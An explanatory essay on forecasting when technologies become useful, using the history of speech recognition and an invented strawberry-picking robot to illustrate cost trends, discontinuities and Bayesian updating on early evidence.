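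In 1969 John Pierce, a senior Bell Labs manager, attacked the whole field in a letter called "Whither Speech Recognition?". Pierce wrote that general-purpose recognition was far away and special-purpose recognition was severely limited. Furui (2015), in an article also called *Whither Speech Recognition?*, summarises the argument that people hear only part of what others say and guess the rest, which is why a native English speaker on a noisy train can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner can't. Pierce concluded that a general recogniser would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition research and resumed it several years later.

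Pierce's timing was good, since another 28 years passed before ordinary computer users could buy software that took continuous dictation. His reasoning was weaker, because the systems that eventually matched professional transcribers had nothing like a native speaker's intelligence. A forecaster who waited for machines to understand English would have missed the change.

The Pentagon's DARPA was more hopeful and began a five-year programme in 1971. According to the speech researcher Roger Moore in *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*, a system had to handle continuous speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with less than 10% error in meaning. The rules allowed an artificial grammar, which limited what people could say.

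Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system beat the target in 1976, with a 1,011-word vocabulary and 5% error. But it accepted only certain sentences about one subject, so it was not much use to an office. The speech scientist Dennis Klatt complained that the best system produced with three million dollars was "a one-man-year Ph.D. thesis".

Raj Reddy, who led the Carnegie Mellon group, predicted in 1976 that a $20,000 system for connected speech would be possible within ten years. In *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014), he and two colleagues acknowledge that it took longer, but that the systems cost much less than he had predicted.

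### Statistics and dictation software

Early recognisers compared sounds with stored recordings or applied rules about language. In the 1970s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and IBM began using hidden Markov models. These represent speech as a chain of hidden states, such as the beginning, middle and end of a vowel, each with its own probabilities of producing different sounds. The computer searches for the words most likely to have produced the recording. A separate language model estimates which words tend to follow each other, so the computer ranks "tea" above "tee" after "a cup of".

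By about 1985, IBM's Tangora, intended for office dictation, could recognise up to 20,000 words. In 1997 Dragon Systems released NaturallySpeaking, which let people dictate to a home computer without pausing between words. Buyers first had to train it for 18 minutes and wait another 20 while it processed their speech. IBM followed with a $99 product that it said could handle up to 140 words a minute.

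Real use was much slower. A 2004 study in a rehabilitation journal, listed in Moore's timeline, suggested that a typical user might enter about 16 words a minute, and that people who already typed faster than 15 were less likely to gain any speed. That rate would have been much faster for someone with injured hands who typed five words a minute, but far too slow for an office worker who typed 40. The novelist Terry Pratchett relied on speech recognition after Alzheimer's disease left him unable to type.

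Price (1998) wrote in *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?* that recognisers did reasonably well with careful speakers in quiet places, but that even minor noise could make them much worse.

### How to count errors

Researchers usually measure accuracy by word error rate:

word error rate = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) ÷ words actually spoken

Suppose someone says "please move my appointment from nine to half past ten", and the computer writes "please move my appointment from five to a half past". It has substituted "five" for "nine", inserted "a" and deleted "ten". Those three errors in ten words give an error rate of 30%. The formula counts all three equally, even though the extra "a" is harmless and the other two could make someone miss the appointment.

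### The slow 2000s

The standard test of conversational speech recognition was Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls between strangers talking about assigned topics. Such calls are harder to transcribe than dictation because people hesitate, correct themselves and leave sentences unfinished.

*Rest in Peas* (2010), an essay that declared speech recognition dead, describes error rates falling from 90% in 1993 to under 50% in 1995 and about 20% in 2001, after which progress stopped. In 2005 DARPA cancelled a large speech programme halfway through its five-year term. At a public demonstration in 2006, Microsoft's software turned "Dear Mom" into "Dear Aunt, let's set so double the killer delete select all". The next year, *PC Advisor* magazine named speech recognition among the 20 worst technologies of all time.

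The essay argued that more data and computing power no longer helped, and that computers would have to understand language before they could transcribe it. Pierce had made a similar argument 41 years earlier. The existing approach had stalled, as the essay said, but language understanding was not what it lacked.

### What deep neural networks changed

In August 2011, Microsoft announced that it had reached an 18.5% error rate on Switchboard with deep neural networks, which pass information through many layers of simple calculations.

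| Date | System | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 to 2009 | Older methods, according to *Rest in Peas* | About 20% |
| August 2011 | Microsoft, with deep networks | 18.5% |
| May 2015 | IBM and Google | 8% |
| 2016 | Microsoft | 5.9% |
| Early 2017 | IBM | 5.5% |
| August 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% |

The first three figures may come from different recordings than the later ones, so the table shows only roughly how far the error rate fell. The 2011 result was easy to overlook because its 18.5% error rate was hardly better than the old plateau. The stronger evidence was a comparison on the same test, in which the new method made a third fewer errors than the traditional one. That implies the traditional method had an error rate of about 28% in that experiment.

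The networks replaced one part of the recogniser, the acoustic model. About 100 times a second, this model takes a slice of sound lasting about 25 milliseconds and estimates how well it fits each hidden state. Older systems described the typical sounds of each state with a mixture of bell curves. A deep network takes in several slices together and learns which features distinguish the states. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), from four research groups, reported in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* that the networks beat the older models on a variety of tests. Researchers could keep the rest of their hidden Markov systems.

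The main ideas were old. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) describes the basic structures of Microsoft's neural networks as long known and cites work on them from 1987 to 1997. Klatt privately predicted in 1987 that neural networks would lead to nothing, and his prediction seemed right for more than twenty years.

The neural networks of the 1980s lacked the data and computing power they needed. Microsoft trained its 2016 system on 2,000 hours of speech. When it trained one of the networks on only 300 hours, the error rate rose from 6.6% to 7.7% on Switchboard, and from 12.5% to 17.0% on CallHome, a harder set of calls between friends and relatives. Training on a single graphics processor would have taken weeks or months, so Microsoft split the work across many processors and finished in one to three weeks.

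Neural language models also helped. Adding them to the same network cut its error rate on Switchboard from 8.6% to 6.6%, and combining several networks lowered the rate to 5.9%. Pierce was right that context matters, but statistics about which words go together supplied much of it.

### Did computers match human transcribers?

Microsoft needed to know how many mistakes people make when transcribing speech before it could claim "human parity". Researchers had often cited a human error rate of 4%, but Xiong and colleagues traced it to a "personal communication" with no clear source. So they added the test recordings to work a commercial transcription company was already doing for Microsoft, without telling the transcribers it was a test. One person transcribed each recording and another corrected the transcript.

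The professional transcribers had error rates of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, compared with 5.9% and 11.1% for Microsoft's system. The Switchboard result was effectively a tie, since the system made only about a dozen fewer errors in more than 21,000 words.

On Switchboard, people left out more words than the computer did (2.7% against 1.8%), most often "I", while the computer wrote the wrong word more often (3.3% against 2.6%). Wrong words may do more harm, because a reader can often guess a missing "I".

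IBM then measured the human error rate on Switchboard more carefully, using several transcribers, and got 5.1%. Neither company's system had matched that. In August 2017 Microsoft announced that its new system had reached 5.1%, but the announcement gave no result for CallHome.

Both human figures are reasonable. The 5.9% reflects ordinary commercial work, which is the alternative most buyers would have, while the 5.1% is closer to what people can do when they take more trouble. The later journal version of Microsoft's paper, *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, replaced "Achieving" in the original title with "Toward" and limited its conclusion to cases with "sufficient matched training data".

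### Accents, noise and narrow tests

In *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved*, Awni Hannun (2017) objected that the test was far too narrow to support a claim of human-level recognition. It consisted of 40 conversations between native English speakers, with little background noise and a separate recording of each voice. Recognisers' accuracy fell much faster than people's when there was noise, and recognisers struggled with accents rare in their training data.

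Hannun also pointed out that a 5% error rate could, in the worst case, mean a mistake in every 20-word sentence. If errors were independent, about 64% of such sentences would contain at least one.

The record-breaking systems were also impractical. They processed each utterance forwards and backwards, so they couldn't finish until the speaker had stopped. Combining several models took two to eight times as much computation for a small gain in accuracy.

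Engineers have largely solved the problem of speed, and by 2021 phones were getting transcripts from remote servers in close to real time. Progress on accents is harder to judge. Spicer still listed them as a problem in 2021, along with the thousands of languages that recognisers didn't cover, and Hannun doubted that anyone could label enough recordings of every accent by hand. OpenAI partly avoided the labelling problem with Whisper, released in 2022, by training it on 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts, about 340 times as much as Microsoft used in 2016. More varied data should help with unfamiliar voices, but proving parity would require a comparison with careful transcribers who know the accents, which the Switchboard results can't provide.

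### When did it start to work?

Microsoft announced its benchmark breakthrough in August 2011, but consumer dictation software had been on sale since 1997. Speech recognition reached a much larger public in October 2011, when Apple released its voice assistant, Siri. Moore, Li and Liao (2016), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, call Siri arguably the field's most significant milestone. Microsoft's result can hardly have led to Siri, which came out only two months later.

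Siri was popular before it was dependable. In a 2012 test of 1,600 common searches, it answered 68% correctly in a quieter setting and 62% on a loud street. Microsoft said in 2013 that it would use deep networks for speech recognition on its phones, and in 2015 Google reported cutting its transcription errors by 49% with a newer kind of network. A 2016 Stanford study found that speech recognition outperformed typing. Dependable everyday use therefore most reasonably dates from about 2015 or 2016, and only for tasks such as short messages, searches and simple commands.

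Speech recognition took longer to become useful for tasks where mistakes are serious. A 2011 study found that breast-imaging reports made with speech recognition were eight times as likely to contain major errors as those typed from conventional dictation. Other technologies took over some of the promised uses. In 1997, researchers expected automatic airline booking by telephone to be normal by 2007, but in a 2015 survey, 41% of respondents thought it would never happen. Moore and Marxer (2016), reporting the results, note that respondents considered websites easier for booking flights.

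### Who saw it coming?

Every six years from 1997 to 2021, organisers of a speech recognition workshop asked researchers when various things would happen. Moore and Marxer (2023) collected the answers in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*. The table gives the median forecasts, with the share who answered "never" in brackets.

| Survey | Computers as accurate as the average human transcriber | Most systems abandon hidden Markov models |
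|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2020 (9%) | Not asked |
| 2003 | 2030 (19%) | 2040 (41%) |
| 2009 | 2035 (19%) | 2033 (29%) |
| 2015 | 2030 (4%) | 2025 (9%) |
| 2021 | 2030 (0%) | 2025 (0%) |

If Microsoft's 2017 result counts as human accuracy, researchers' forecasts got worse as the event approached, from three years off in 1997 to 18 years off in 2009. But the median forecast in 2021 was still 2030, so most of that year's 21 respondents evidently didn't think the Switchboard result amounted to human accuracy. The survey never specified which speakers or recordings would count.

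Deep networks first succeeded inside hidden Markov systems, where they replaced the bell curves in the acoustic model. Someone who waited for researchers to abandon hidden Markov models would therefore have missed the breakthrough.

The public also heard little of the researchers' doubts. The 1997 answers were so negative that the attendees, worried about the effect on funders, agreed not to publish them. Moore published them eight years later.

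Public optimists had a mixed record. In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that people would create most text by speaking by 2009, which was badly wrong. Bill Gates was better at predicting what companies would offer than what people would choose. He said in 2004 that speech would be in every device within ten years, and by 2014 it was in many smartphones. In 2008 he also expected people to do more internet searches by speech than by typing within five years, but they didn't.

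*Speech Recognition Technology*, a critique from the 1990s, argued that small improvements would not produce human-level performance and called for a revolution based on more basic research. This was a good diagnosis, but the critique didn't identify neural networks as the answer. By January 2016, when Microsoft's chief speech scientist predicted human parity within three years, error rates had already been falling quickly for several years.

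Extending the error trend from before 2010 would not have given the right date either. The figures in *Rest in Peas* imply that errors halved about every 3.7 years between 1993 and 2001. A forecaster who extended that trend from 2001 would have expected a 5% error rate in about 2008, nine years too early. Using the average rate of improvement from 1993 to 2009 gives 2024, seven years too late. Errors were flat from 2001 to 2009, so extending that trend never gives 5%.

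## Why does usefulness seem to arrive suddenly, and what signs come first?

A technology can improve at the same pace for decades and still seem to become useful suddenly, because most buyers ignore it until it is good enough for their needs. It is hard to predict when that will happen, even when the trend is steady. In speech recognition, extending past trends gave dates that ranged from nine years too early to seven years too late.

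### Steady improvement and a sharp threshold

Suppose a strawberry robot picks a kilogram of fruit for $10, while human pickers charge $1. If the robot's cost falls by 10% a year, it will match the human price in about 22 years:

ln(10) ÷ −ln(0.9) ≈ 22

A small change in the rate makes a large difference to the date.

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after three years | Years until the robot costs $1 |
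|---|---|---|
| 7% | $8.04 | 32 |
| 10% | $7.29 | 22 |
| 13% | $6.59 | 17 |

The first and last dates are 15 years apart. But after three years the two costs differ by only $1.45, and one bad harvest could hide that difference.

Sales give little warning either. Suppose nearly all farms would switch to the robot at prices between $1.20 and $0.80. If its price falls 10% a year, it takes 20 years to reach $1.20 and less than four more to reach $0.80. There would be almost no sales for 20 years, and then most of the market would switch within four. If a few farms would pay $5, the first sales would come after about seven years and the change would look more gradual. The change therefore seems more sudden when buyers are willing to pay similar prices.

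*Will It Ever Fly?* (Golder and Tellis, 1997) found that sales of new appliances and similar household goods typically stayed low and then took off, with an average increase of more than 400%. In 16 product categories introduced after the Second World War, the takeoff came after an average of six years. By then the price had fallen to 63% of its original level, but market penetration was only 1.7%. Many managers didn't know that successful products usually had a takeoff, and tended to forecast sales growth in a straight line.

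Golder and Tellis also built a statistical model that used price and market penetration to predict takeoff. Its expected average error was 1.2 years, even when predicting only one year ahead. The averages describe products that did take off, so they can help predict when a successful product will take off, but not which products will succeed.

### Wright's law

Costs don't fall just because time passes. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright (no relation to the Wright brothers) published a study of aircraft production that led to what people now call Wright's law. It states that the cost of each unit falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production doubles:

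cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative production)^ω

If costs fall by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, the exponent ω is about −0.32, and a tenfold fall in cost takes a little over ten doublings. The company would have to build almost 1,300 times as many robots as it has built so far.

This creates a problem for expensive technologies, because few people will buy a robot that costs ten times as much as a human picker. Someone has to pay for early production, such as a government, a small group of buyers with an unusual need, or another industry that uses the same parts.

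Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested Wright's law on 51 products and technologies. It forecast costs about as well as a simple yearly trend, because cumulative production tends to grow at a fairly steady rate. For example, if production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, costs fall by about 10.6% a year. The two methods give different answers when production speeds up or stalls. Which one is better is still an open question, according to Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*

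A total cost can also stop falling because one part of it never gets cheaper. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that wind turbines had become about 4% cheaper each year, while the cost of installation and other equipment had not fallen. They therefore expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. A buyer who would switch to wind only at $30 might never do so, even though turbines kept getting cheaper.

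### How uncertain is the date?

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong a forecast that extends a cost trend is likely to be. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the effects of the shocks last. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error is roughly:

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

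Here K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend slightly and repeating that mistake in every year of the forecast.

Farmer and Lafond tested this by making 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies as if from many past dates, using six years of data to predict costs up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew with the length of the forecast, as the formula predicted, but they were about twice as large as predicted, partly because good and bad years tend to come in runs. A version of the formula that allows for these runs matched the errors well.

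They used that version to estimate when solar panels might undercut a rival, and it can be applied to the robot too. Suppose the company has 20 yearly changes on record, the average fall is 10% a year, and a typical shock is also about 10%, which is normal for a technology that improves this fast. If human pickers still charge $1, the chances are roughly:

| Years from now | Chance that the robot costs less than $1 |
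|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 15 | 15% |
| 22 | 50% |
| 30 | 77% |
| 40 | 90% |

So 22 years is a reasonable central forecast, but the robot has a 15% chance of being cheap enough within 15 years and a 23% chance of still being too expensive after 30. The last two rows are less reliable because Farmer and Lafond had much less data for such long forecasts.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. The error bands they calculated from the other 53 therefore apply to technologies that are already getting cheaper. A forecaster can't use them to predict whether a machine that nobody has yet sold will get cheaper.

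### How often does progress really jump?

Some technologies improve abruptly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measured jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 is 100 years of progress at that rate, made in five, so it counts as a 95-year jump.

The group examined 38 trends, such as the size of ships and the length of bridges, and counted jumps of more than ten years' progress. It found 88 jumps, caused by 63 events, in 20 of the trends. But many of the earlier trends were so irregular that it was hard to say what progress to expect. Only ten events caused a jump of more than 100 years that was clearly out of line with the past trend.

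Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained one of these large, clear jumps. That is too high for technology in general, because the researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. In the essay *a prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere instead took 50 technologies from a general Wikipedia list and judged that 12 had made a big jump. Sempere guessed that about four of these (8% of the list) would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and put the chance of such a jump in any one year at about 0.1%. These are one person's quick judgements, but 8% is a better starting point than 32% for a technology chosen without regard to jumps.

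According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), two of AI Impacts' ten events look like steady progress that reached a threshold. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger ship. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole distance. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, was similar. A missile that coasts most of the way must travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so anyone who followed the speed of rockets could have anticipated the jump.

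Other jumps were not very useful. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month in 1858 and took 16 hours to send a 98-word message. The jump to nuclear weapons did matter. After a thousand years of progress, explosives had reached about twice the power of TNT per unit of weight, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

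AI Impacts also found large jumps in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size. It found none in the six trends that came closer to measuring what the product was for, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day. Six trends are not many, but the difference makes sense because an engineer can often improve one feature dramatically by sacrificing others. A record for a single feature is therefore weak evidence of usefulness.

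Smaller steps are common even in products on sale. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) studied 29 measures of electronic components, such as memory speed, and counted 63 periods in which the best products improved by more than about 26% a year. Of those periods, 49 lasted only one year. A flat year or two is therefore weak evidence that a technology has stopped improving.

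### Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi

Two famous stories suggest that even inventors can't foresee success. Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for 50 years, according to the account he gave a French flying club in 1908. The brothers flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and within four years he was overseeing the first one. The philosopher Toby Ord and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky have used these stories to argue that people shouldn't rely on experts who say a technology is far away.

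Aird's reply, *Failures in technology forecasting?*, argues that the stories are weaker evidence than they seem. Wright was recalling, seven years later, a private remark that may only have expressed frustration. When asked what he meant by "remote possibility", Fermi said "ten percent", and the physicist Isidor Rabi told him that 10% was not remote if it meant that they might die. A single 10% forecast can't show that Fermi was a poor forecaster, but the exchange shows why people should ask experts for numbers, since many listeners would take "remote" to mean much less than 10%.

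Aird's main objection is that people chose these stories because they were striking. Someone who searched history for embarrassing forecasts would find a few whether experts were usually right or usually wrong, so finding them is weak evidence about how reliable experts are, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

In the discussion of Aird's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo replied that selected stories can still be informative if they come from a short list. If there have been only 100 important technologies, and both aircraft and nuclear weapons took almost everyone by surprise, then at least 2% of important technologies arrive that way. This is a good argument against putting the chance at one in a thousand, but it shouldn't change the mind of someone who already puts it at 5%.

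### Why a list of successes predicts nothing

Selection causes the same problem for anyone looking for early signs of success. Evans writes in *Not even wrong* that people dismissed aircraft, cars, telephones and personal computers as toys, but plenty of other inventions that looked like useless toys never became anything more.

To judge whether a sign predicts usefulness, a researcher has to compare how often it appeared among successes and among failures. Suppose experts had mocked nine of ten technologies that became useful and nine of ten that failed, while six of the successes and one of the failures had early customers who came back to buy more. The likelihood ratio is 9/9, or 1, for mockery and 6/1, or 6, for repeat customers. Repeat customers are therefore the better sign, even though mockery was more common among the successes.

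Plausible signs can also fail when tested. M'Hamdi and Jeong first predicted advances in electronic components from four measures of past progress. When they added 20 measures of the market, such as competition between manufacturers, the predictions got worse in 15 of 19 test years. Advances to which the larger model assigned a 20–30% chance happened only about 11% of the time.

Researchers who study new products have often treated falling prices and new companies entering the market as signs that sales will soon take off. Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007) point out exceptions to both. Turbojet engine prices rose in the early years because quality was improving so quickly, and relatively few companies entered the early markets for dishwashers and vacuum cleaners.

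### Which signs deserve the most weight?

The table grades six possible signs against both successes and disappointments. The first three are trigger conditions, which bring a threshold closer, and the others are early signals. The grades are judgements based on a few well-known cases. Measuring the likelihood ratios would require a large sample of technologies chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out.

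| Sign | A success that showed it | A disappointment that showed it | Strength as evidence of routine use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another industry makes a key component cheap | Speech recognition used graphics processors developed for video games | Virtual reality headsets used smartphone screens but were still not mainstream in 2020 | Moderate, if that component was the main obstacle |
| A need or a rival changes | The pandemic created demand for mRNA vaccines | The 1970s energy crisis raised spending on fusion | Moderate if the technology is nearly ready, otherwise weak |
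| Developers find an easier first task | Dictation software helped people who couldn't type | Hydrogen fuel cells worked in forklifts, but hydrogen cars didn't catch on | Strong for the easier task, weak for the harder one |
| Independent groups repeat the result | Four research groups found that deep networks improved speech recognition | Laboratories around the world copied the Soviet tokamak after 1969, but none has led to a power plant | Weak, though it is strong evidence that the effect is real |
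| Users spend their own money | Early buyers paid thousands of dollars for a mobile phone | Customers bought Segway scooters, which never transformed city travel | Fairly strong, if they pay the full price |
| Users buy again | Mobile phone customers kept paying their monthly bills | Passengers flew on Concorde for 27 years, but supersonic travel didn't spread | Strong, but it comes late and may apply only to a small market |

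Repeat purchases get the highest grade because a customer who buys again has already discovered the product's faults. But they are close to routine use by definition, so they are more useful for confirming that a technology works than for predicting that it will. They can also miss problems on the manufacturer's side. Concorde's passengers were willing to pay for its flights, but that didn't make it worthwhile for companies to build more supersonic airliners.

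The trigger conditions come earlier but are less reliable. For example, cheap drones and industrial fibre lasers made laser weapons much more attractive, yet the US Army still disarmed its laser-equipped Strykers. A forecaster should ask which obstacle has kept the technology below its threshold and whether the new conditions remove it.

mRNA vaccines show how a forecaster might have followed the obstacles. These vaccines carry genetic instructions that cause a person's cells to make a piece of a virus, which trains the immune system to recognise it. In 1990 researchers showed that mRNA injected into mice could make their muscles produce a new protein. But the molecule broke down easily and could trigger inflammation. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported a chemical change that made immune cells react to it much less. Fatty particles could protect the molecule, and in 2018 US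 regulators approved a different kind of RNA drug that used them.

The pandemic then created an urgent need for vaccines and brought in the money for very large trials. In late 2020, two mRNA vaccines proved about 95% effective at preventing COVID-19. No regulator had authorised an mRNA vaccine for public use until that December, so a forecaster who counted approved products would have had no warning. A forecaster who tracked progress on the obstacles would have seen good progress on two of the biggest, but would not have known that the vaccines would work so well.

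Hydrogen cars showed promising signs too. General Motors built a van powered by hydrogen fuel cells in 1966. Industry already produced hydrogen in bulk for fertiliser and oil refining, and governments wanted cleaner cars. Fuel cells found a market in warehouse forklifts, which can all refuel in one place. But car drivers needed filling stations wherever they went, and companies had little reason to build stations for so few cars.

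Toyota began selling its hydrogen car, the Mirai, in 2014. Ten years later there were still fewer than 100,000 hydrogen cars in the world, compared with tens of millions of battery-powered ones. Batteries had become much cheaper, and many drivers could charge them at home, so the growing demand for cleaner cars mostly benefited battery-powered cars. Toyota also gave American customers up to $15,000 of free fuel, so its sales are weaker evidence that drivers preferred hydrogen.

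## How far should a first success move a forecast?

A first success can justify a large change in the forecast for the task it concerns, but usually a much smaller change in other forecasts. Suppose, for example, that "routine use" of the invented strawberry robot means that at least 20 farms pay the full price for a second season within five years. Before seeing a demonstration, a forecaster gives this a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9.

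The agriculture ministry then declares the robot ready for use. The forecaster thinks there was a 60% chance of this happening this year if routine use is coming, and 15% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 4, which raises the odds to 4:9 and the forecast to 31%.

Suppose instead the news is that a large farm that supplies supermarkets, and could have hired pickers, has used the robot every day for a whole harvest. The forecaster would have given this a 42% chance if routine use is coming and a 3% chance if it isn't. The ratio is 14, so the odds become 14 to 9 and the forecast rises to 61%.

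The farm's harvest was less likely than the ministry's declaration if routine use is coming (42% against 60%), but it is stronger evidence because it would rarely happen otherwise. Ministries sometimes declare things ready too early. Israel's Iron Beam laser, for example, was still not operational 11 months after it was declared ready. If the forecaster thought the ministry had a 30% chance of approving a robot that farms wouldn't go on to use, the declaration would be only twice as likely with routine use coming as without it, and the forecast would be 18%.

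All these probabilities are guesses. But a forecaster who writes them down before the news arrives can't adjust them afterwards to fit the excitement.

### When two reports share a source

When both pieces of news arrive, we can multiply 4 by 14 only if the two reports are independent once we know whether routine use is coming. In that case, the ratio is 56 and the forecast is 86%. The reports aren't independent if, for example, the ministry based its decision on the farm's records.

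The forecaster should then ask how likely the declaration was, given that the farm had already used the robot. Suppose the ministry would approve the robot in 90% of such cases if routine use is coming and in 75% if it isn't. The declaration's likelihood ratio is now only 1.2, so it raises the forecast from 61% to 65%.

A shared source can also be wrong. Suppose the only evidence of the farm's harvest is a statement from the robot company. The company would always announce a real success, but it would also claim one 10% of the time when there was none. The chance of seeing the statement is then about 48% if routine use is coming and 13% if it isn't. The ratio of these chances is 3.8 instead of 14, which lowers the forecast from 61% to 29%. The forecast should stay at 29% even if fifty newspapers repeat the statement, so a visit to the farm would be more useful than all their articles.

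Many people don't make this correction. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) found that many participants counted overlapping information twice, so their beliefs swung too far. On a scale where 0 means allowing fully for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it, the median participant scored 0.68. In a version where participants earned almost twice as much money, the median was still 0.65. It fell to 0 when Enke and Zimmermann simplified the problem, which suggests that drawing a diagram of who got their information from whom may help.

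### Harder tasks

The farm's success should also raise the forecast for harder tasks, such as picking raspberries, which are softer. Suppose companies will sell a raspberry robot only if the strawberry robot reaches routine use, and that if it does, there is a 20% chance they will sell one by the same date. The news then raises the chance of a raspberry robot from 2% (20% of 10%) to 12% (20% of 61%).

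This calculation assumes that the 20% stays the same, but whether it should depends on how the robot succeeded. If the farm grew its strawberries on raised shelves so that the fruit hung clear of the leaves, the success may be little help with raspberry bushes. The forecaster might then cut the 20% to 5%, which would leave the raspberry forecast at only 3%. Laser weapons pose the same problem, since destroying a nearby plastic drone is much easier for a laser than destroying a distant missile.

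Evans recommends asking for a theory of why a technology will improve. He compares the Wright brothers' aircraft with the Bell Rocket Belt, a jet pack from the 1960s. The aircraft could fly only about 200 metres, but nothing in principle prevented it from improving greatly. Six years later, Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel. The Rocket Belt flew for 21 seconds and burned almost a litre of fuel per second. A half-hour flight would have needed nearly two tonnes of fuel, far more than anyone could carry.

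Evans says this comparison doesn't rely on hindsight. That is true of the Rocket Belt, because anyone could have done the fuel calculation in 1962. It is less clear for the aircraft, since even Wilbur Wright seems to have had doubts about human flight two years before he flew. Theories of this kind may be more useful for ruling out progress than for predicting it.

Evans also describes technologies that stall until something else is invented. In the late 19th century, the inventor Hiram Maxim thought he had solved every problem of flight except the engine, because his steam engines were too heavy for their power. The internal combustion engine later solved that problem, but Maxim could not have planned for it. A forecaster should ask whether the robot company can do the harder task with parts it already has, or needs something that nobody has invented.

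### The promoter's next promise

*Predicting the Next Big Thing*, by Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, argues that correctly predicting a surprising success can be a sign of poor judgement. People tend to trust someone who has made such a prediction, but those who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions, as NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains. The argument starts from a formal model, and the pattern also appeared in two laboratory experiments and in data on professional forecasters.

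Suppose half of all promoters are enthusiasts, who promise success 95% of the time regardless of the technology's prospects. The other half are careful, and promise success for 60% of the technologies that will succeed and only 5% of those that won't. When a technology succeeds, more enthusiasts than careful promoters will have predicted it, so a promoter who predicted it has only a 39% chance of being careful, down from 50%.

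The promoter's record on technologies that failed is much more informative. If the same person had also declined to promise a technology that later failed, the chance that they are careful would rise from 39% to 92%.

The robot company both predicted the robot and built it, and building it is good evidence of its engineers' skill. They may be able to build the next machine, but the forecaster should still be wary of the date the company announces for it.

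### Other long-promised technologies

Suppose the forecaster also has a list of ten other long-promised machines, two of which became useful. With the uniform prior used earlier for repeated failures, the chance that the next one succeeds is (2 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 25%. If the strawberry robot succeeds, the list has three successes in 11 cases and the chance rises to 4/13, or 31%. With a longer list of 20 successes in 100 cases, one more success would raise the chance by less than one percentage point.

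Even the rise from 25% to 31% may be too large. If the forecaster added the robot to the list because it was in the news, they may have missed two other machines that failed that year without news coverage. Counting those too gives 4/15, or 27%.

The robot's success also doesn't help predict which machine will succeed next. Neither does past mockery, because people have laughed at technologies that succeeded and ones that failed. Evans therefore rejects both the claim that a mocked technology will succeed and the claim that it will fail because it looks like a toy.

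Selected successes can be very persuasive. In an experiment reported in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, participants saw successful companies whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated, then bet on a new company. Those who had seen the dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a company with a dropout founder, even though participants acknowledged that the examples were biased.

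A success is better evidence about another technology if both faced the same obstacle. If the strawberry robot succeeded because its new camera finds fruit under leaves, forecasts for tomato-picking robots should rise too, but the forecast for fusion power should not change. Similarly, when deep neural networks improved speech recognition, that was a good reason to raise forecasts for machine translation, which also depends on learning patterns from large amounts of language.

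### Has the process changed?

These calculations give old cases as much weight as new ones. That is a mistake if the success marks a change of regime, meaning a change in the process that produces the results. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* gives the example of a fictional stock whose price varies around $10 until an event, perhaps a favourable court ruling, and around $20 afterwards. A trader who kept averaging all past prices would underestimate the price for a long time after the change.

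One way to handle such changes appears in *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment*, a study of how people learn. Its model moves the old prediction part of the way towards the newest observation, by this fraction:

weight on the new observation = Ω + (1 − Ω) × τ

Ω is the probability that the process has just changed, and τ is the weight the observation should get if it has not. When a change is certain, the old data should get no weight.

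Suppose a trader predicts a price of $10. The price normally has a standard deviation of $1, a change happens on 2% of days, and any price from $0 to $40 is equally likely after a change. If the price is $12, there is only a 1% chance that something has changed. The chance is 10% at $13 and 79% at $14. If τ is 0.05, the trader should raise the prediction to about $10.12 after seeing a price of $12, but to about $13.20 after seeing $14. So a surprise twice as big can justify a change in the forecast more than twenty times as large.

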